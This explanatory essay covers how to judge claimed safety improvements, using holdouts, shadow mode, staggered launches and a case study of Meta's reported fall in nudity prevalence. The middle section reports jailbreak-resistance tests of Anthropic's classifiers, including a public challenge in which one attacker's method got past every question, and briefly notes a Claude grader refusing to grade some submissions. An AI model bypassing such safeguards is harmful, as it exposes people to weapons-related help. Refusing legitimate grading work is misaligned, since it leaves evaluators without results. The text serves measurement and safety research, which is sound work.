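Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, a page updated in March 2026, describes a holdout that limits how long people go without protection. The company leaves a small subset of rule-breaking content up for at most 28 days, compares it with content it has acted on, and then enforces its rules on what it left up. It never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation.

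Meta gives the maximum as 7 days in an undated copy of the same page, so the limit seems to have changed at some point, which would itself be a measurement change. Suppose a typical post gets 1,000 views in its first week and another 200 over the next three weeks, and normal enforcement removes it after 100 views. With a 7-day holdout, enforcement seems to prevent 900 views per post. With a 28-day holdout, it seems to prevent 1,100, although Meta's enforcement is no better than before.

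Another option is to randomise a filter's decisions instead of its users. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how the payment company Stripe evaluates its fraud filter. In the simplest version, Stripe allows a random 5% of the payments that the filter would have blocked. In an invented example, the filter would block 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds occur among the payments the filter would have allowed, so the filter's sensitivity is 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or 89%.

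A better version allows a smaller share of payments as the risk score rises, because letting an obvious fraud through costs money and Stripe learns little from it. The analyst then weights each allowed payment by one divided by its chance of being allowed, so a payment that had a 1% chance counts as 100 payments.

Chatbot developers have an even safer option. They can let the model write an answer, keep it from the user, and have a grader judge whether it would have been harmful. Stripe can't do the same because it can't tell whether a payment was fraudulent unless the payment goes through. Withholding the answer does mean that the developer can't see what the user would have done with it.

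A company can also compare a new safeguard with the old one, so that nobody goes unprotected. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) tested a system at Meta that chooses how to respond to suspected automated data collection, for example by blocking the request or demanding a CAPTCHA. The comparison group kept the existing rules. Over two weeks on each platform, the new system reduced the volume of abuse by 59% on Instagram but by only 4.5% on Facebook. The researchers attribute this gap to how mature the old and new systems were on each platform. Because this kind of test measures only the improvement over the existing protection, a small effect could mean that the existing protection was already good.

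Two weeks may also be too short to show whether an effect lasts. In a separate case study, Wilson and colleagues describe adversaries who learned to evade one of the system's responses. A holdout that ended before they adapted would have overstated that response's long-term benefit.

### Staggered launches

Most companies already roll out large changes gradually. In a staggered launch, the mitigation reaches different regions on different dates, and the regions still waiting serve as a temporary holdout for comparison. In the next table, the mitigation reaches Region A in March and Region B in May, and the company changes its classifier everywhere in April.

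| Flags per 100,000 conversations | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 190 | 161 | 108 | 108 |
| Region B | 190 | 190 | 135 | 108 |

In March only Region A's numbers fall, and in May only Region B's do, so those drops follow the mitigation. In April both regions' numbers fall by about a third, which suggests that the classifier caused that drop.

Real regions are never this similar, and with only two, a local event in the right month could look like a success. Using more regions and choosing their launch order at random makes this much less likely. Eight regions can launch in 40,320 different orders, so unrelated local events are very unlikely to follow the one the company drew. The design fails if the measurement also changes in each region when the mitigation launches, for example because the company retrains that region's reviewers on the same date.

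A company that can't stagger its launch can still change the measurement and the mitigation on different dates. It should normally delay the measurement change, since that leaves nobody unprotected. In 2026, Meta introduced AI tools both for enforcing its rules and for measuring prevalence. It could have held back the new measurement for one reporting period. The first change in prevalence would then have come from enforcement or user behavior, and the next would have shown the effect of the new measurement.

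### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a filter examines real traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking it. If the existing safeguards stay on, nobody loses protection. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report such a trial at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran a new filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A first stage that needs little compute passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that needs more, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

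The researchers call this substantially lower than the 0.38% reported for an earlier system, which would be a fall of 87%, but the two figures measure different things. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 0.38% is the increase in refusals when researchers added the filter to an older model. That increase was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and wasn't statistically significant. The 2026 paper also compares production refusal rates, and the previous generation of filters has a rate of 0.073%, which makes the fall about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%.

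A shadow trial can also serve as an overlap period, because it shows how much a new classifier flags before it starts blocking. But it can't show how users react to being blocked. Some will give up and others will rephrase their request, so the number of requests the classifier would have blocked doesn't measure how much harm it will prevent.

### The same model with and without its safeguards

Developers can test the same model with its safeguards on and off, without exposing users to the unprotected version. For the 2025 study, Anthropic generated 10,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training and tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Anthropic tested both versions against the same kinds of attack over the same period, so changes in users, logging or reporting rules can't explain the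 difference.

The result applies only to the attacks in the test, which couldn't adapt to the defence. In a public challenge that February, people could keep trying, and 339 participants got past at least one of eight questions. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the next two days. One of them used a single method that worked on every question. The classifiers clearly made attacks much harder, but a 95% reduction on prepared prompts doesn't mean they would stop 95% of determined attackers.

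Grading can also differ between the two versions. In the public challenge, the automated grader, a Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. An unprotected model writes more dangerous text, so a grader like this might refuse to grade more of its answers. If the developer counted those refusals as failed attacks, the safeguards would look less effective than they were.

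*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. In a demonstration from early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. On a test of related knowledge, o1 scored 70–75% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. If somebody bypassed the safeguards, o1 would therefore probably be more dangerous, which the compliance rates alone don't show. At the time, OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1, but Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards.

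OpenAI's 2026 work on sensitive conversations included a comparison of this kind, but only for side effects. The company had introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. It compared answers in everyday chats with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in user preference. This is evidence that the summaries don't make ordinary answers worse.

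The reported safety gains are harder to attribute. Across multiple conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. But OpenAI had also changed the model's training and policies, so the summaries may have produced anywhere from almost none of the gain to all of it. The post also gives no starting rates. If 52% is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 61%, which cuts unsafe ones by about a third, or from 60% to 91%, which cuts them by more than three-quarters. OpenAI could separate the causes by running the same test on models with the old and new training, each with and without summaries.

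## Judging a claimed improvement after the fact

Most people who read a safety figure can't run a holdout or re-score the company's records. They have only the published series, the date of the mitigation and the company's explanation. They can still work out how large a change in measurement would produce the same result, and look for signs that such a change happened.

A claim in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) is a good test case. Meta reports that adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a fall of 29% using the middle of each range. Meta says it achieved this by using large language models "to close enforcement gaps".

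However, Meta had also planned to use AI tools in measuring prevalence, starting with the reports after March 2026. Those were the *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026), which included the report showing the fall. That report's key takeaways don't mention AI in the measurement. As of June 2026, *Getting better at measurement*, the page where Meta promises to share changes to its methods, didn't mention AI labelling either and was still dated January 2022. If Meta wasn't yet using the tools for the second-quarter figures, they can't explain the fall. The checks below show how much it matters if Meta was using them.

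### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series is the standard method when there are many months of data but no comparison group. The analyst fits a trend to the figures from before a change, extends it, and looks for a jump on the date of the change:

expected count = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the change

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The term a is the starting level, b is the earlier trend, c is the jump, and d is any change in the trend.

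Suppose misuse reports start at 1,000 in January and fall by 20 a month, to 900 in June. On 1 July the company launches a mitigation that prevents a fifth of all cases. July's count is 704, which is 176, or 20%, below the 880 expected from the old trend. An analyst who compared the average for January to June (950) with the average for July to December (664) would credit the mitigation with a 30% fall, because that comparison includes the decline that was already under way.

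The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed on the same date. The first assumption often fails because people act after things have been unusually bad. Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a particularly deadly year, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

The second assumption fails if the company also replaces its classifier on 1 July. The analyst then needs a second "after" variable for the classifier, which is identical to the first: 0 through June and 1 from July. A jump of −176 from the mitigation and 0 from the classifier fits the data perfectly, but so do jumps of 0 and −176, or −300 and +124.

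Meta's series is too short even for the simple version. Labelling changes had already affected Facebook's nudity figure in the third quarter of 2025, so at most two quarters before 2026 were measured the same way. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so we couldn't tell a trend from random variation. Older figures don't help much. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) gives a figure of only 0.03% for the end of 2021, but Meta has changed both its labelling and its enforcement since then.

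### The break-even calculation

For a break-even calculation, the analyst assumes that the mitigation did nothing and works out how far the measurement would have to change to produce the whole fall. Leaving false positives aside, measured prevalence is true prevalence multiplied by sensitivity, so:

break-even sensitivity = old sensitivity × new figure ÷ old figure

For Facebook, the ratio is 0.075 ÷ 0.105, or 0.71, so a drop in sensitivity to 71% of its former level would explain the entire reported decline. Meta publishes ranges, so the true ratio could be between 0.64 (0.07 ÷ 0.11) and 0.80 (0.08 ÷ 0.10). The next table uses the midpoints and assumes that labellers recognised 75% of violating views at the end of 2025.

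| Share of violating views recognised in the second quarter of 2026 | True change in prevalence |
|---|---|
| 54% | 0% |
| 60% | −11% |
| 75% | −29% |
| 90% | −40% |

The last row is plausible because Meta's stated aim was to measure prevalence better. If the AI tools recognise more violations than people did, nudity fell by more than Meta reported.

Better measurement could also have lowered the figure by removing false alarms. The figure fell by 30 views in every 100,000. According to Meta's 2022 document, at least two people reviewed every sampled item at the time, and a third decided if they disagreed. If each reviewer wrongly labels 1% of harmless items as violations, and their mistakes are independent, this procedure mislabels about 0.03% of harmless items, or 30 in every 100,000. Replacing the reviewers with a tool that made no such mistakes would cut the figure from 105 to 75 even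 if Meta removed no posts. The 1% error rate may be too high, since most posts obviously contain no nudity. But reviewers probably also make the same mistakes on the same borderline pictures, so additional reviews would catch fewer of them.

A break-even calculation shows only how large the measurement change would have to be. We still have to judge whether a change of that size is believable, and Meta's own record can help. Instagram's nudity figure rose at the end of 2025, and Meta attributed the rise to labelling. That rise was proportionally larger than the change needed here, though in the opposite direction. If Facebook's figure had fallen by 90%, a change in labelling would be a much less believable explanation.

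Chance is an unlikely explanation too. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) says that an estimate needs roughly 100 positive labels to have a relative error of no more than 20%. Meta's range for late 2025 is only about 5% either side of its midpoint, and a simple random sample would need about 1,700 positive labels to give a range that narrow. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that the ranges for another of the company's figures are 95% confidence ranges. If the prevalence ranges are also 95% confidence ranges, sampling error is very unlikely to produce two that don't overlap. But such ranges may not account for labelling errors. Facebook (2020) warned that ignoring reviewers' mistakes can make both a prevalence estimate and its confidence interval wrong.

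### Negative controls

A negative control is a series that is measured in the same way but that the mitigation should not affect. Suppose a company launches a filter against fraud, and recorded fraud falls to 0.61 of its old level. Recorded violent threats, which the filter doesn't target, fall to 0.85 of their old level in the same month. Dividing 0.61 by 0.85 gives 0.72, so the filter itself probably reduced fraud by about 28%, and the rest of the recorded fall probably comes from the measurement.

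This correction assumes that the measurement change affects both series in the same proportion, that the mitigation does not affect the control, and that nothing else changes the control at the same time.

Meta's other categories are possible controls. Their prevalence stayed about the same in the first half of 2026, except that violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to real-world events. If the new tools had cut sensitivity to 71% of its earlier level in every category, the true prevalence of violent content would have risen by 85% on Facebook and more than doubled on Instagram, and every category that looked steady would have risen by about 40%. It is very unlikely that all the steady categories rose by just enough to hide the loss, so they are good evidence against a general loss of sensitivity.

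They are much weaker evidence against a change that affected only nudity on Facebook. Meta's labelling changes have often affected only one figure. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), better training of labellers raised only the figure for violent content on Facebook. Changes in the second and fourth quarters of 2025 raised only the figure for nudity on Instagram. Meta described one other such change in 2024 and 2025, in the third quarter of 2025, and it affected several categories together.

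Some of the controls are also poor. News events can change the prevalence of violent content whatever Meta does. For terrorism and for suicide and self-injury, Meta's 2022 document gives only a ceiling, "at most 0.05%", which could stay the same even if labellers missed a third more of the violations. There are few series to choose from, too. An independent compilation of the data up to 2025, *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, has Facebook prevalence for only five policy areas.

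The best control is nudity on Instagram, because the same rules apply there. Meta doesn't list it among the categories that changed in 2026. If a new tool were worse at recognising nudity, both apps' figures would probably have fallen. The category's absence from the list therefore counts in Meta's favour, but only if Meta introduced the tool on both apps at the same time.

If Meta's explanation is right, one might expect better enforcement to have reduced nudity on Instagram too, since the company was bringing its more advanced AI systems to several of its platforms. Perhaps Facebook had larger gaps in enforcement, or Meta used the language models there first. The key takeaways don't explain the difference.

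Meta's precision figure, the share of content it acted on that broke its rules, is another control. Meta estimates it by labelling samples of that content. If the same labellers had stopped recognising 29% of violations, they would have judged many correct removals to be mistakes, and precision would have dropped from about 90% to about 64%. It averaged around 91% on Facebook at the end of the first half of 2026. But nudity made up only about 2% of the content Facebook acted on in late 2021, when most of the total was spam. At that share, if labellers missed more violations only in nudity, overall precision would fall by about half a percentage point, too little to notice. The check also fails if Meta uses different labellers for the two figures.

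### Surveys, victims and outside audits

An independent source, one that doesn't use the company's pipeline, can help check a claimed improvement only if it covers roughly the same harm and its own method stayed the same. Waymo's count of airbag crashes came close to being such a source, because the new damage threshold didn't affect it.

For nudity on Facebook, a survey would be a reasonable source. Suppose each person sees 500 posts a week and violating posts are spread evenly among them. If prevalence fell from 0.105% to 0.075%, the share of people who see at least one violating post in a week would fall from 41% to 31%. Two surveys of 1,000 people each could easily detect that difference. But a minority of users probably see most of the nudity, so the real difference would be smaller. People have their own ideas of what counts as nudity, but that matters little if those ideas, the survey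 question and the way of choosing respondents stay the same.

Reports from victims are more useful for harms such as blackmail or sexual images shared without consent than for ordinary nude pictures, because few people would report every one they came across. The analyst also has to assume that victims are as likely to come forward as before, but a publicity campaign or a new reporting button can change that.

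The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditors examined. Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, audited Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found that Meta had calculated them fairly according to its stated criteria. The auditors gave no assurance about how Meta identified and labelled violations. They also warned that different acceptable techniques can produce "materially different measurements", and noted that the effects of a new method appear in the period when Meta adopts it. Such an audit could approve the figures for both 2025 and 2026 even if a new labelling tool caused the whole difference between them.

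An outside check, Integrity Institute's *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022* (2022), found that 17.5% of Facebook's most viewed content broke the company's rules, up from 10% a quarter earlier. These percentages imply a list of about 40 items, so the rise amounts to three items. Most of the violations concerned inauthentic behavior, and the analysis relied on Facebook to say which rule each item had broken.

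In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit, reported that Meta had run more than 300 ads that year with suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports that they reached more than 29,000 people. These ads are a serious failure of enforcement, but they provide little evidence about nudity in ordinary posts. Without a matching count for 2025, we also can't use them to tell whether enforcement got better or worse.

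### Timing and shape

Different causes tend to leave different patterns in a series. A new labelling tool usually produces a single step in its first period of use, while a mitigation that reaches users in phases produces a gradual fall. A drop caused by late reports affects only the newest months and disappears as the missing reports arrive. To use these patterns, the analyst has to know when each change took place and assume that it had its usual pattern, which can be wrong, since a labelling tool that is phased in would also produce a gradual fall.

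Meta announced its AI enforcement systems and AI measurement tools on the same day, so the announcement dates don't help distinguish their effects on reported prevalence. Its quarterly prevalence data includes two points after the end of 2025. A fall spread over both quarters would fit phased enforcement slightly better, and a fall in only one would fit a new measurement tool slightly better, but two points are too few to establish which was responsible.

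Outside evidence suggests that enforcement was changing around this time. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that Meta was speeding up its move to AI moderation and sending more of its human review work to language models. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) described AI systems deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake. Neither article shows that Meta removed more nudity, but they make it hard to argue that only the measurement changed.

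The amount of content Meta acted on would be more informative. On its own this count is ambiguous. As *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out, a rise in takedowns could reflect more hate speech, more moderation or a change in policy. Together with prevalence, it helps to separate the explanations:

| What happened | Nudity Facebook acted on | Measured prevalence |
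|---|---|---|
| Language models found violations that earlier systems had missed | Rises, at least at first | Falls |
| People posted less nudity | Falls | Falls |
| Only the labelling of samples changed | Stays the same | Falls |

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* charts both for nudity, along with the share of violations Meta found before users reported them and the numbers of appeals and restored posts. A rise in takedowns with no rise in restored posts would support Meta's account. The table assumes that Meta counted removals the same way throughout. Also, faster removal alone could lower prevalence without raising the number of takedowns.

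### How believable Meta's explanation is

Meta's explanation doesn't require a large improvement in enforcement. Suppose Facebook would have had 525 violating views per 100,000 without enforcement, and Meta prevented 80% of them in late 2025, leaving 105. To reduce that to 75, Meta would have had to prevent 86%. Closing a few gaps in enforcement could achieve that, especially if they involved posts that many people see.

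Meta gives some reasons to expect such gains. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Meta also promises to let the new systems take over enforcement only after they consistently outperform the existing methods. But its strongest early result was for sexual solicitation, which is a separate category from nudity, and wider language coverage would help less with pictures than with text.

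A real fall therefore seems more likely than not. Enforcement did change, the steady figures elsewhere rule out the simplest measurement explanation, and there is no good evidence that the reported fall is false. But nudity may have fallen by much less than 29%, or by more, because a small change in false alarms or a moderate change in sensitivity would substantially change the result.

If Meta used AI tools for the second-quarter figures, it could narrow this down with little effort by running the tools over the samples its reviewers labelled in late 2025 and publishing the result. A figure close to 0.105% would mean the tools had little net effect on the measurement, at least for content from that period. A figure close to 0.075% would mean they could account for the entire fall. Meta could also test the tools on expert-labelled examples, as Dobi and colleagues do at Pinterest, and publish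 the error rates.

### Questions to ask about a reported reduction

A reader can put the same questions to any company that reports less harm:

| Stage of the pipeline | Question |
|---|---|
| Logging | Did the company keep and examine the same share of activity in both periods, or did some of it move to where the company can't see it? |
| Detection | Did the classifier or its threshold change, and how many of the old records does the new version flag? |
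| Labelling | Did the same kind of reviewer or model apply the same guide, and what were the error rates in each period? |
| Reporting | Did the rules on who must report, or on what, change, and did both periods have equal time for reports to arrive? |
| Counting | What counts as one case, what is the total divided by, and did either change? |
| Publication | Who chose the figure and the dates to compare, and did they choose before seeing the results? |
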